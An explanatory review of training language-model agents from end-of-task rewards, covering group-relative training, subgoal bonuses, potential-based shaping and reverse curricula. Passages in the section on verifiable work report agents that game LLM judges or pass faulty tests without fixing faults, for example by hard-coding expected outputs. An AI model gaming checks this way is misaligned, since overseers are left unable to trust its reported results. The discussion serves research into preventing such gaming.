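# Subgoals and self-play as sources of training tasks for AI agents under a fixed final reward

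## Training an agent from a reward given only at the end

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running a command or opening a web page. It reads the result of each action before taking the next, and continues until it stops or uses up its budget. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks many times, a scoring rule assigns each attempt a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the behavior in high-reward attempts more likely. On long tasks, the agent often receives a reward only at the end, and only if it has finished the task. An agent that almost never finishes therefore gets almost no information about how to improve.

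Developers can respond by giving the agent easier or additional practice without changing how they grade the finished task. They might break the task into intermediate results, or have models invent tasks for one another. Alternatively, they can change the grading to reward the agent for steps along the way. The better choice depends largely on whether there is a reliable way to check the finished work.

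A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing what to do next. In a language model, the policy is the network, which assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. A *state* is the situation in which the policy chooses. Strictly, the state includes everything that affects what happens next, such as the contents of every file in a code repository, but an agent sees only part of this. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the history as the state, which consists of the task prompt followed by every output of the model and every reply from the environment so far. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task. The *terminal reward* is the score for the whole rollout, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, and every step before the last earns nothing.

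*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how training assigns credit to individual actions, puts the length of rollouts at 10 to more than 100 turns. In one setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The whole rollout gets a single reward of 0 or 1, so if the agent issues a ruinous command on turn 3 and then works sensibly for sixty turns, the sensible turns get the same score as the mistake.

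### The objective, and where a designer can change it

Training tries to find the policy π with the highest expected reward:

J(π) = E[ R(x, τ) ], with task x drawn from D and rollout τ produced by π on x.

Here D is a distribution over tasks, in practice the training set and how often each task comes up. R(x, τ) is the terminal reward for rollout τ on task x. The formula gives the average reward the policy would earn over endless attempts, each on a task drawn at random from D. When the reward is 0 or 1, the average for a single task is its *solve rate*, the share of the policy's rollouts on that task that succeed.

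A designer can change D to choose which tasks the model practises on, or change the starting state so that a rollout begins with part of the work already done. *Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, organises training around the states from which the current policy can already finish reliably. A model that first learns to imitate demonstrations, which are records of successful attempts by people or other models, begins with a higher solve rate, although demonstrations don't appear in the formula. A designer can also change R by adding rewards during the attempt to the final one, which is called *reward densification*. Partial credit for intermediate results is a common form. Added rewards based on a potential function, which assigns a number to each state, can leave the best policy unchanged under certain conditions.

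Changing the reward R changes what counts as doing well. Adding new tasks and starting states can also do harm, because it alters the average that training maximises, and a policy trained on easy tasks may be good only at easy tasks. But it doesn't change what a score of 1 on the target task means.

### Group-relative training

Policy-gradient methods do the maximising by trial and error. The network has adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, and for any rollout one can compute the direction in which to nudge θ to make that rollout more probable. The algorithm collects some rollouts, multiplies each one's direction by a weight, and moves θ along the sum:

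Δθ ∝ Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇θ log πθ(τᵢ | x)

The weight Aᵢ, called the *advantage*, is positive for a rollout that did better than some baseline and negative for one that did worse. The environment's replies add nothing to the direction, because their probabilities do not depend on θ.

Where does the baseline come from? In the older method PPO, a second network learns to predict the score, and it is typically about as large as the model in training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper scheme, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. The model attempts the same task G times, and the group's own average becomes the baseline:

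Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training that scores each rollout against others on the same task is called *group-relative*. Agents are now commonly trained on groups of rollouts with outcome rewards. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes this practice for both coding and web search.

If one rollout in a group of eight succeeds, the mean reward is 1/8. The success gets an advantage of √7, about 2.65, and each failure gets about −0.38, so training pushes hard towards the success and gently away from each failure. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0, so the rewards don't change the parameters. Many implementations add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which can still change the parameters, though not towards solving the task.

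If the solve rate is p and rollouts are independent, all G succeed with probability p^G and all G fail with probability (1−p)^G. A group therefore carries no signal with probability

p^G + (1−p)^G.

When all rollouts for a task succeed, the lack of a training signal is mostly harmless because the model has little left to learn from that task. The lack of a signal is a more serious problem when they all fail. This problem is not specific to GRPO, because a failed rollout also has a weight of zero when there is no baseline.

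Wasted groups are common. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes on mathematics problems and found that 28–45% of training batches gave no usable signal for this reason. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) reports results on machine-made tasks in which a model reads a story and must reconstruct the optimisation problem behind it. Before any filtering by difficulty, all eight attempts failed on 55.7% of the valid tasks, and only 32.3% had both successes and failures.

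One option is to modify the algorithm. When all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, a method by He and colleagues inserts invented reward values into the group, which shifts its average and makes the advantages non-zero. They report accuracy 4–6 percentage points higher than GRPO's. But if every rollout in the group failed, they all receive the same negative advantage, so the update discourages every attempt without distinguishing near misses from hopeless ones.

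### A task with six subgoals

A *subgoal* is an intermediate result on the way to finishing a task. For example, an agent repairing a software fault might have to get the program running, reproduce the fault, find the cause, write a fix, make the failing test pass, and keep all the other tests passing. Even if the agent achieves each of these six subgoals half the time, given that it achieved the ones before, it solves the whole task only (1/2)^6, or 1/64, of the time. In a group of eight attempts, the chance that none succeeds is (63/64)^8, or about 88%.

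Half of the agent's rollouts fail at the first subgoal. One in 64 reaches five subgoals and fails at the last, and another one in 64 succeeds. The terminal reward is 0 whether a rollout fails at the first subgoal or the last.

The same arithmetic for other lengths, still with even odds at each subgoal, runs as follows.

| Subgoals remaining | Solve rate | Groups of 8 with no signal | Groups of 32 with no signal |
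|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 1/8 | 34% | 1.4% |
| 6 | 1/64 | 88% | 60% |
| 12 | 1/4096 | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Real tasks are more complicated than this, and agents can often recover from a failed step, but trained agents still show the basic pattern of reasonable odds at each step and very low odds overall. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning. The original model assigned the trained model's individual actions about the same probability as its own, but it assigned the trained model's complete successful rollouts a far lower probability than the trained model did. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a task is made of subproblems with equal odds of success, the training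 update's signal-to-noise ratio shrinks with the square root of the solve rate. In one of the paper's simulated tasks, a single success took more than 12 million samples.

The simplest remedy is a larger group. For the six-subgoal task, a 95% chance of at least one success requires 191 rollouts. At 131,000 tokens each, that is about 25 million tokens for one task in one round of training. The number of rollouts needed is roughly inversely proportional to the solve rate. In *Explorer-Zero*, Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) calculate that a task with a 1% solve rate needs at least 299 rollouts to bring the chance of a wasted group below 5%.

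Using larger groups works rather well when the model already solves some of the tasks. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a benchmark of chores in simulated everyday apps. They used groups of 32 rollouts, and a rollout earned its reward only if it passed every test at the end. The average success rate on the benchmark's standard test tasks rose from 22.8% to 79.5%. A rerun with groups of eight scored 16.4 percentage points lower, but it also used fewer rollouts in total, so group size may not account for the whole gap. This is good evidence that a reward given only at the end can greatly improve a model that already has some success. However, a model that starts by completing more than a fifth of the tasks is far from the bottom row of the table. On mathematics problems with a solve rate close to zero, Fu and colleagues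 found that outcome rewards alone produced no progress.

This is why researchers are interested in changing what the model practises on. With subgoals, an agent can start from an intermediate point or practise reaching one as a task in its own right, so it no longer needs six lucky steps in a row to succeed. A *curriculum* is the choice and order of training tasks. It is usually adapted to what the model can almost do, which keeps training near solve rates at which groups of attempts contain both successes and failures. In *self-play*, as *CompassPlay* (2026) describes it, a proposer creates problems, a solver attempts them and a verifier checks the answers. Self-play can produce many tasks of suitable difficulty, often by using a separate reward to steer the proposer. It could also save considerable labour, since the data for AppWorld took five months of human effort, according to Liu and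 colleagues.

### Work that a program can check, and work that it cannot

Training from a final reward requires a *verifier*, a program or environment check that decides whether an attempt succeeded. *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, requires a trainable task to have a fixed starting state, a completion state that the task's generator can reach, and a verifier that returns 0 at the start and 1 at completion. A domain is *verifiable* when it has a reliable verifier. Software repair is the standard example for agents because the project's own tests either pass or fail on the agent's patch.

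An agent might instead have to research a market and advise a company whether to enter it. This work falls in an *unverifiable domain*, where no available check can reliably decide the outcome. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) defines such domains by subjective criteria such as aesthetics and creativity. That seems too narrow for agents, because the market advice may prove plainly right or wrong in five years, but training needs a score much sooner.

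When no program can check the work, the usual substitute is a *judge*, a language model or other learned model that scores it. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) lists three drawbacks: the judge has its own biases, its competence limits what the policy can learn, and scoring each rollout takes more compute. Optimising against a judge also encourages *reward hacking*, which means gaining reward without achieving what the reward was supposed to measure. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with ordinary language-model judges scored higher and higher with the judge that supplied their reward as training went on, while their scores from a separate, more trusted judge began to fall.

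Agents can also exploit programs that check their work. A test suite covers only the cases someone thought to write down, so an agent can pass the tests without fixing the fault. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, cites a benchmark of reward hacking with tools on which the model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a related model with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. One pair of models is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, but it shows that "verifiable" describes how far one can trust a check, and that this trust can be misplaced.

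A *fixed terminal reward* scores the target task by the same rule throughout training and gives the agent nothing for intermediate steps. It avoids additional rewards, which an agent can earn without completing the task. The designer can then change only the tasks, the starting states and the demonstrations. How much can changing these help training?

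## Which changes to training leave the best behaviour unchanged

A change to training is harmless in principle if the policy that scores best after the change is also the best on the target tasks. New tasks and new starting states meet this standard under fairly mild conditions, but added rewards meet it only if they have a particular form. Both results are about an optimal policy, one that no other policy beats. Training in practice stops well short of an optimal policy, and many of its problems arise before that point.

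### Changing the tasks and the starting states

The objective J(π) is an average over tasks, so one can write it as a sum:

J(π) = Σₓ D(x) · pₓ(π)

Here D(x) is task x's share of training, and pₓ(π) is the policy's solve rate on that task. Suppose that what the policy does on one task doesn't limit what it can do on another. A large enough network could in principle achieve this, because an agent reads the task prompt before it acts. A single policy can then maximise every term in the sum at once, and the weights D(x) don't affect which behaviour maximises each term. A designer can therefore double the share of easy tasks or add a thousand invented ones without changing the best policy on each target task.

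The argument holds only if every target task keeps a weight above zero. If a task's weight falls to zero, its solve rate drops out of the sum, and the objective no longer rewards solving it. A curriculum can begin with easy tasks, but it must eventually include every target task.

Starting some rollouts from a new state, such as one with half the work done, likewise adds a term to the sum. If the agent sees the full state, one policy can be the best from every starting state, because the best way to finish a half-repaired program doesn't depend on how it came to be half repaired. Here too, training has to include the original start, since an agent that only practises from the halfway point has no reason to learn the first half.

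Agents usually see only part of the state, though, and then the mix of starting states matters even with unlimited training. For example, an agent about to alter a database may be unable to tell whether anyone has backed it up. It has to behave the same way in both cases, and the best compromise depends on how common each case is. If training often starts the agent just after a backup, skipping the backup becomes the better choice on average, so the agent will also skip it when no backup exists.

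### Why the mix matters in practice

A language model has no separate compartment for each task. The same parameters produce its behaviour everywhere, so a habit it picks up on one task tends to appear on others. Take a policy with one habit that it either has on every task or on none, such as rerunning the whole test suite before it submits. On the target tasks the habit raises the solve rate from 20% to 50%. On easy practice tasks with a tight budget it lowers the rate from 90% to 80%, because the agent sometimes runs out of turns. If the target tasks make up a share w of training, the habit changes the average score by

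0.3w − 0.1(1 − w),

which is positive only if w is above 1/4. Below that, training removes a habit that more than doubles the solve rate on the work the designer cares about. A network that could tell the two sorts of task apart would rerun the tests on one and skip them on the other, but it would have to learn the distinction first.

Learning the best behaviour takes informative rollouts, which are scarce on hard tasks. If a task requires six subgoals and the model has even odds on each, only about 12% of groups of eight rollouts contain a success. If such tasks make up 1% of training, roughly one group in 850 gives any signal about them. An easy task with even odds of success gives a signal in more than 99% of its groups. The easy tasks therefore supply nearly all the updates and shape the model's habits long before the hard tasks have much influence.

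Yi and Song (2026) describe a stricter version of this limit in *HARNESSMDP*. They trained a controller to decide when a language-model agent should retrieve information, draft, check, revise or submit, while the language model itself stayed fixed. The controller learned from a fixed collection of past rollouts, each scored only on its final result. It raised the final score by 18.2 percentage points on an adapted benchmark of retail customer service, but it could only strengthen patterns that the collection already contained. A model that generates its own rollouts is less confined, but it can still only reinforce what it tries, and the task mix strongly influences what it tries.

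Another problem with invented tasks is that their checks may be faulty. Suppose honest work passes the check with probability p on every task, while a trick, such as hard-coding the expected output, always passes a faulty check and never passes a sound one. If a share f of the training tasks have faulty checks, the average reward is p for honest work and f for the trick. A policy that must use one approach for every task therefore does better with the trick when f exceeds p. That threshold is half the tasks if p is 1/2, but only about 1.6% of them if p is 1/64.

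The policy can't treat tasks entirely separately, so the trick can spread from faulty tasks to others and do damage there. The *task gate*, the filter that decides which generated tasks may enter training, therefore has to be stricter when the honest work is harder.

### Bonuses that reward the wrong agent

Added rewards can change which policy is best even when training is unlimited and every check is sound. Suppose finishing a task earns 1, and the designer adds a bonus of 0.4 for each of three subgoals. An agent that reaches all three subgoals but never finishes the task gets 1.2, while one that finishes by a shortcut that skips the subgoals gets 1, so training rewards the failure more than the success.

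An agent can do both and earn 2.2 if it can finish reliably after reaching the subgoals. But even if it finishes only one time in ten by that route, it still averages 1.3, which is more than it would earn from a shortcut that works every time.

The damage is greater when the agent can collect the same bonus repeatedly. The standard example comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), where *shaping* means adding rewards that guide the learner. The agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal, which *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024) puts 1,000 metres from the start.

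Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, describes an agent that learned to balance a bicycle with a penalty for falling over as its only feedback. The agent observed the bicycle's lean and the position of the handlebars, and chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift its weight. On average, it fell about 500 times before it learned to stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

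Riding to the goal went less well at first. The agent received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away. Randløv and Alstrøm report that it "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters around the starting point". On each lap, the agent earned reward while the bicycle was heading towards the goal and lost none while it was heading away. About twenty years later, according to the 2024 paper, researchers using better algorithms trained a single agent to reach the goal without shaping.

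Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a numerical example of the problem. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. If it repeats this for long enough, it gets more reward than it would from reaching the goal.

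### Rewards based on a potential

The bicycle's reward would have been safe if riding away had cost as much as riding towards the goal had earned. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a theorem. The designer picks a potential Φ for each state, for instance a higher one the closer the agent is to finishing. When an action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

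F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A reward t steps away has weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is at most 1, so later rewards count for less when γ is below 1. With γ = 1 there is no discounting, and F is the change in potential, so the agent gains reward equal to any rise in potential and loses reward equal to any fall.

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. They also proved that adding a reward of any other form makes a worse policy optimal in some tasks, so using another form safely requires further knowledge of the task.

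To see why the theorem holds, add up the extra rewards over a rollout that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. With three steps and no discounting, the total is

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + (Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Every state in the middle appears once with a plus sign, when the agent enters it, and once with a minus sign, when the agent leaves. A sum that collapses like this is called *telescoping*. Discounting doesn't prevent it, because both appearances of a state carry the same power of γ. In general,

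Σₜ γᵗ F(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), with t running from 0 to N − 1.

The route has dropped out. Without discounting, a bicycle that rides in a circle gains exactly nothing from the potential.

Only the potentials at the start and end of the rollout are left. The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does. Of the two, only the final potential Φ(s_N) can favour one policy over another, because the agent's choices determine where the rollout ends.

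Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows how giving endings different potentials can break the guarantee that shaping leaves the best behaviour unchanged. In the example, one ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the reward on the last step is 1,000γ for the first ending and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the first is higher whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step, but that doesn't help, because the same imbalance can occur one step earlier.

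Setting the potential to zero in the state where a rollout stops does help, and this includes rollouts that stop only because they have run out of steps. The same state can keep its ordinary potential in rollouts that continue past it. The condition also matters when there are several learners. In a two-player game that Grześ analyses, a large potential on one final state creates a new equilibrium in which both players head for an outcome worth −10.

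The original proof works differently, and Klassen sets it out step by step. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected future reward for taking action a in state s and then acting optimally. With the shaping added, this becomes Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). The same amount is subtracted for every action available in a state, so the order of the actions doesn't change. The corresponding identity holds for any policy, so a policy that falls 0.02 short of the best expected reward with shaping also falls 0.02 short without it. This is useful because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

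### The bonus example with a potential

In the earlier example, without discounting, let the potential Φ be 0.4 times the number of subgoals reached so far, and zero once the rollout stops. The agent still receives 0.4 each time it reaches a subgoal, but when the rollout ends, the potential falls to zero and all of these subgoal rewards are subtracted from the agent's total.

| What the agent does | Terminal reward only | Bonus of 0.4 per subgoal | Potential, zero at the end |
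|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches three subgoals, never finishes | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Finishes by a shortcut | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reaches three subgoals, then finishes | 1 | 2.2 | 1 |

Taking the shortcut is now better than never finishing, and the two ways of finishing are equally good, as they were under the terminal reward.

The last two columns differ only in the deduction at the end of the rollout. If the final potential stayed at 1.2, the telescoping sum would reproduce the bonuses exactly. A language-model agent's state can be the whole history of the rollout, so Φ can be the running total of all bonuses earned so far, including repeated ones. Without discounting, any bonus scheme then has the required form at every step except the last, and it leaves the best behaviour unchanged if the last step subtracts the total. Some designers use a looser fix, capping partial credit so that a failed rollout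 can't outscore a successful one.

Yi and Song restate the theorem for agents of this kind, with a final potential of zero, and prove that a bonus for a particular action can change which behaviour is best. If an agent gets a bonus for checking its work, its best strategy may include checking when there is nothing to check. They used no intermediate rewards in their own training, so checking became more common only if rollouts that included it ended with better scores than others on the same task.

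### The same optimum, different learning

Shaping with a potential that ends at zero leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but it has no effect at all in some algorithms. In group-relative training, all the rollouts in a group start from the same state, s₀. If the algorithm scores each rollout by its undiscounted total reward, the potential adds the same number, −Φ(s₀), to every score. The group's average shifts by that number too, so every advantage stays the same. If all eight rollouts in a group fail, their advantages are still zero, even if one of them completed five subgoals.

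A potential can speed up learning only if the algorithm assigns credit to each step separately. The agent then receives extra reward as soon as it makes progress, and the offsetting deduction comes later.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explained how this help works in Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps a table with an estimate of future reward for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the relevant entry towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Wiewiora compared a Q-learner that receives the shaping reward with one that doesn't, but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s.

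Given the same experience, both learners make the same corrections. The shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first learner's update, and the second learner gets the same two terms from its initial estimates for the next state and the current one. The tables therefore always differ by Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, any rule that chooses by comparing the actions' estimates behaves identically in both learners.

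A potential is thus a first guess about how promising each state is. Experience gradually corrects the guess, so it can't change what the learner eventually settles on, but a poor guess can slow learning. Wiewiora points out that if the initial estimates are too low, the time needed to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In environments without randomness, estimates that are too high avoid this problem.

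The ideal first guess is the true expected reward under the best policy, but a designer who knew that would have already solved the task. Ng and colleagues used rough estimates instead. In one experiment, an agent had to collect four numbered flags in order on a grid and then reach the goal. Klassen reports the potential as −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) · t, where n is the number of flags collected and t is a rough estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. Each flag therefore raises the potential by t/5.

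Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, used 160 training runs on two small navigation tasks to measure how much the choice of potential matters. The agent had 324 steps to cross a 9 × 9 grid through the single opening in a barrier, which was wall in one task and lava in the other. Stepping into the lava ended the attempt with a reward of 0, while reaching the goal gave a reward of up to 1, reduced by the time taken. The agent had no memory and saw only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 window of cells around it. All runs used PPO, and only the reward differed between the conditions compared.

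One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal and ignored the barrier. Another used the length of the shortest walkable path, which leads through the opening. A third condition repeated the bicycle mistake by rewarding the agent for getting closer in a straight line without penalising it for moving away. The results below are from ten runs per condition on the lava task with the larger window.

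| Added reward | Average final success | Runs that never learned | Early attempts ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 1 of 10 | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 3 of 10 | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 0 of 10 | 28.9% |
| Bonus for progress, no charge for retreat | 0% | 10 of 10 | 7.7% |

None of the 20 runs with the progress bonus learned anything useful on the wall task either. The agents went round in loops until time ran out. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that an agent moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells can collect a discounted total of about 2, which is more than the reward for reaching the goal and is the failure the theorem rules out.

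The two potentials both leave the best policy unchanged, but they led to very different learning. The agent's narrow view doesn't undermine this guarantee, because the sum of the shaping rewards telescopes in every rollout whatever the agent can see. The time limit leaves a small remainder, because the experimenters didn't set the potential to zero there. Without shaping, the agent's main difficulty was finding the opening, and 88% of the attempts that ran out of time had never crossed the lava line. The shortest-path potential leads the agent to the opening, while the straight-line potential often leads it up against the barrier and didn't detectably speed up learning compared with no shaping. The shortest-path potential's advantage over no shaping was borderline statistically significant with the larger window and clearer with the smaller one.

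The deaths in lava result from the same condition that keeps the best policy unchanged. Both potentials rise from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, and lava must also have a potential of 0 because it ends the attempt. Under the straight-line potential, an agent halfway to the goal receives an immediate reward of about 0.5 for stepping into lava, but only about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over a whole attempt, the shaping adds up to the same amount whether the agent dies or succeeds, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent that has barely begun to learn can't yet estimate this. In a simulation, these deaths add some training time. If practice runs touch real systems, the guarantee doesn't protect those systems from what the agent does while learning, because it covers only the final policy.

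Shaping also caused failures that nobody has explained. On the wall task with the smaller window, all ten runs without shaping learned the task, but three of the ten with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that discounting was responsible. With a negative potential and γ = 0.99, the agent gets a little reward on every step, even when it stands still. They shifted the potential upwards so that standing still earned a negative reward instead, but two of ten runs still failed.

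These experiments used a simple agent on tiny grids, so the percentages are little evidence about language models. But the extra reward for stepping into lava follows from the algebra, so it can arise wherever potentials are negative and a bad ending must have a potential of zero.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) notes that the classical guarantee applies to a potential that stays fixed, whereas many current systems revise their guidance during training. Language-model agents would also strain this assumption, because a model that estimates how close a half-finished repair is to working would probably be revised during training too.

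In the navigation experiments, the helpful potential came from a complete map of the grid, including the opening that the agent had trouble finding, but nobody has a comparable map for a software fault before it is fixed.

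## Starting the agent partway through the task

When someone has already fixed a fault, a developer can use the record of their steps to train an agent without rewarding it for following them. The agent starts from a point late in the record and earns its reward only by finishing the task. As the agent improves, the developer moves the starting point back towards the beginning. Researchers call this a *reverse curriculum*.

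### Moving the cut back

Suppose a developer has one complete, successful repair of the software fault with six subgoals.

1. The developer replays the repair up to the fifth subgoal. The program now runs, the fix is in place and the failing test passes.
2. The agent takes over. It only has to get all the other tests to pass as well.
3. The usual verifier scores the finished task as 1 or 0. The agent earns nothing for the five subgoals it inherited.
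4. Once the solve rate from this point is high enough, the developer moves the cut back to just after the fourth subgoal, and so on until nothing of the example is left.

If the agent has a 50% chance of completing each subgoal, its solve rate from the first cut is 1/2, and fewer than 1% of groups of eight give no signal, compared with 88% from the beginning of the task. The agent also improves at the last subgoal before it has to complete the last two. If it reaches 90% on each subgoal before the cut moves back, its solve rate after the first move is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. When the cut reaches the beginning, the solve rate is 0.5 × 0.9⁵, about 30%, and only 6% of groups give no signal.

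*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) generalizes the argument. The reverse curriculum replaces one search for all n subgoals with n searches, each of which succeeds about as often as the model reaches a single subgoal. If the model reaches each subgoal half the time, six subgoals take about 12 attempts in total instead of 64, and twelve take about 24 instead of 4,096.

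The agent learns the end of the task first because the verifier checks only finished work. To practise the first subgoal alone, it would need a separate check for that subgoal.

### From robot arms to text

*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to simulated robots, on tasks such as sliding a ring onto a peg. A reward for bringing the ring closer to the bottom of the peg fails, because the robot learns to put the ring down beside the peg and never lifts it over the top. The method needed only one state in which the task was done, not a solved example. The robot made short runs of random movements from that state, and the states it passed through became the first starting points. The method kept those from which the robot succeeded sometimes but not always, and made more random movements from them to find harder ones.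 It also mixed in starting points from earlier rounds so that the robot wouldn't forget how to do the task from them.

A year later, in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) applied a reverse curriculum to an Atari game in which random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. They recorded one game that scored 71,500 points, using a tool that let them rewind their mistakes. The agent started near the end of this recording. The starting point moved earlier whenever at least 20% of the agent's attempts matched or beat the recording's score from that point on. They also tried moving it on a fixed schedule, but found that on hard games it had to follow the agent's progress.

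The trained agent scored 74,500, more than any previously published result. It collected diamonds that the recorded player had missed, and it used a key that reappears after a while, which Salimans and Chen hadn't known. The game awards points throughout rather than only at the end, but the agent earned nothing for resembling the recording, so it was free to improve on it. The result comes from a single run, because training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors.

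Language models made the technique much easier to use in mathematics. When a model works in text, its state is just the text so far, so a developer can start it halfway by pasting the first half of a solution into the prompt. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced a version called R3, which rewards only the outcome. As Amani and colleagues describe it, R3 cuts each solution at line breaks, or into a fixed number of pieces where there are no clean breaks, and trains on all the starting points mixed together. It doesn't move the starting point backwards during training, although the title suggests it does.

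### How much of the solution to reveal

Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, measured how much a partial solution helps. They collected 147 competition problems that Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, had failed to solve in 64 attempts each. After 1,200 steps of ordinary group-relative training, the model still failed all eight attempts on more than three quarters of them. Zhu and Han then had a stronger model write solutions, and showed the small model, as it was before training, a growing share of each one.

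| Share of the solution shown | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved at least once in eight attempts | 2.2% | 34.0% | 53.6% | 72.3% | 85.4% |

These averages rise smoothly, but accuracy on a single problem often doesn't. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) plot five problems on which the model's accuracy stays near zero until the revealed part contains the key idea, and then jumps. Revealing the same share of every solution can therefore make one problem far too easy and give no help on another. In *QuestA*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 26,000 problems. With half of each solution in the prompt, the model solved 17,741 problems in all eight attempts, so it had nothing to learn from them. With a quarter, it failed every attempt on 3,155 problems, not many fewer than the 3,812 it failed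 without a hint. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) addresses this by choosing hints for how much they help where reasoning gets stuck, regardless of their position in the solution.

AdaBack, a method from Amani and colleagues, adjusts how much of the solution to reveal for each problem separately. It keeps a lower and an upper limit on the share to reveal and draws a share at random between them. If the model does well enough, the upper limit drops to that share and the lower limit returns to zero. If it does badly, the lower limit rises to that share. This is roughly a binary search for the smallest hint that still produces successes.

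Zhu and Han noticed that when all the training problems are hard, AdaBack's search settles on a hint that works and then tends to stay there. In their run, the share of practice without any hint levelled off at about 40%. They removed the search's lower limit, so that a success permanently reduces the largest hint a problem can get and a failure changes nothing. They reasoned that a success proves the model can manage with less help, whereas a failure is weak evidence of what it will manage a few hundred steps later. With this change, the share of practice without hints reached about 60%.

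### Results on problems attempted without help

An agent that can solve a task from the halfway point may still fail when it starts from the beginning, so what matters is its solve rate on the whole task with no hint. Five studies report this rate, all with outcome rewards and mostly on mathematics.

Amani and colleagues trained Llama 3 models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. AdaBack's clearest gain came on a test that joins pairs of school problems to make longer chains of steps. The larger model scored 0% with reinforcement learning alone, 42.7% when it imitated the solutions first, and 49.2% with AdaBack. On the single problems, AdaBack's lead over imitation followed by reinforcement learning shrank to 0.6 points. They also built a 16-step puzzle, much like a longer version of the six-subgoal task, in which a guess at each step is right half the time. With ordinary reinforcement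 learning, the model earned only the small reward for a correctly formatted answer. AdaBack learned the puzzle in under 700 rounds, while R3's unordered mixture had still not reached a perfect score after 16,000.

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the model trained briefly with half of each solution as a hint and then for much longer with a quarter. Its average score on five sets of competition problems rose from 53.1% to 63.3%. Without hints, the same model trained on the same problems reached 60.4%, so most of the improvement came from the choice of hard problems. The hints added nearly 3 points and roughly halved the training needed to reach 60.4%.

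Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, chose problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they took the shortest opening of a human-written solution that led to at least one success, then trained on equal numbers of problems with and without this opening. Compared with training on the same problems without help, this raised the share solved at least once in 16 attempts from 32.9% to 42.5%. The success rate of a single attempt rose much less, from 13.6% to 15.5%. The help mainly enabled the model to solve more problems at least once, and most attempts still failed.

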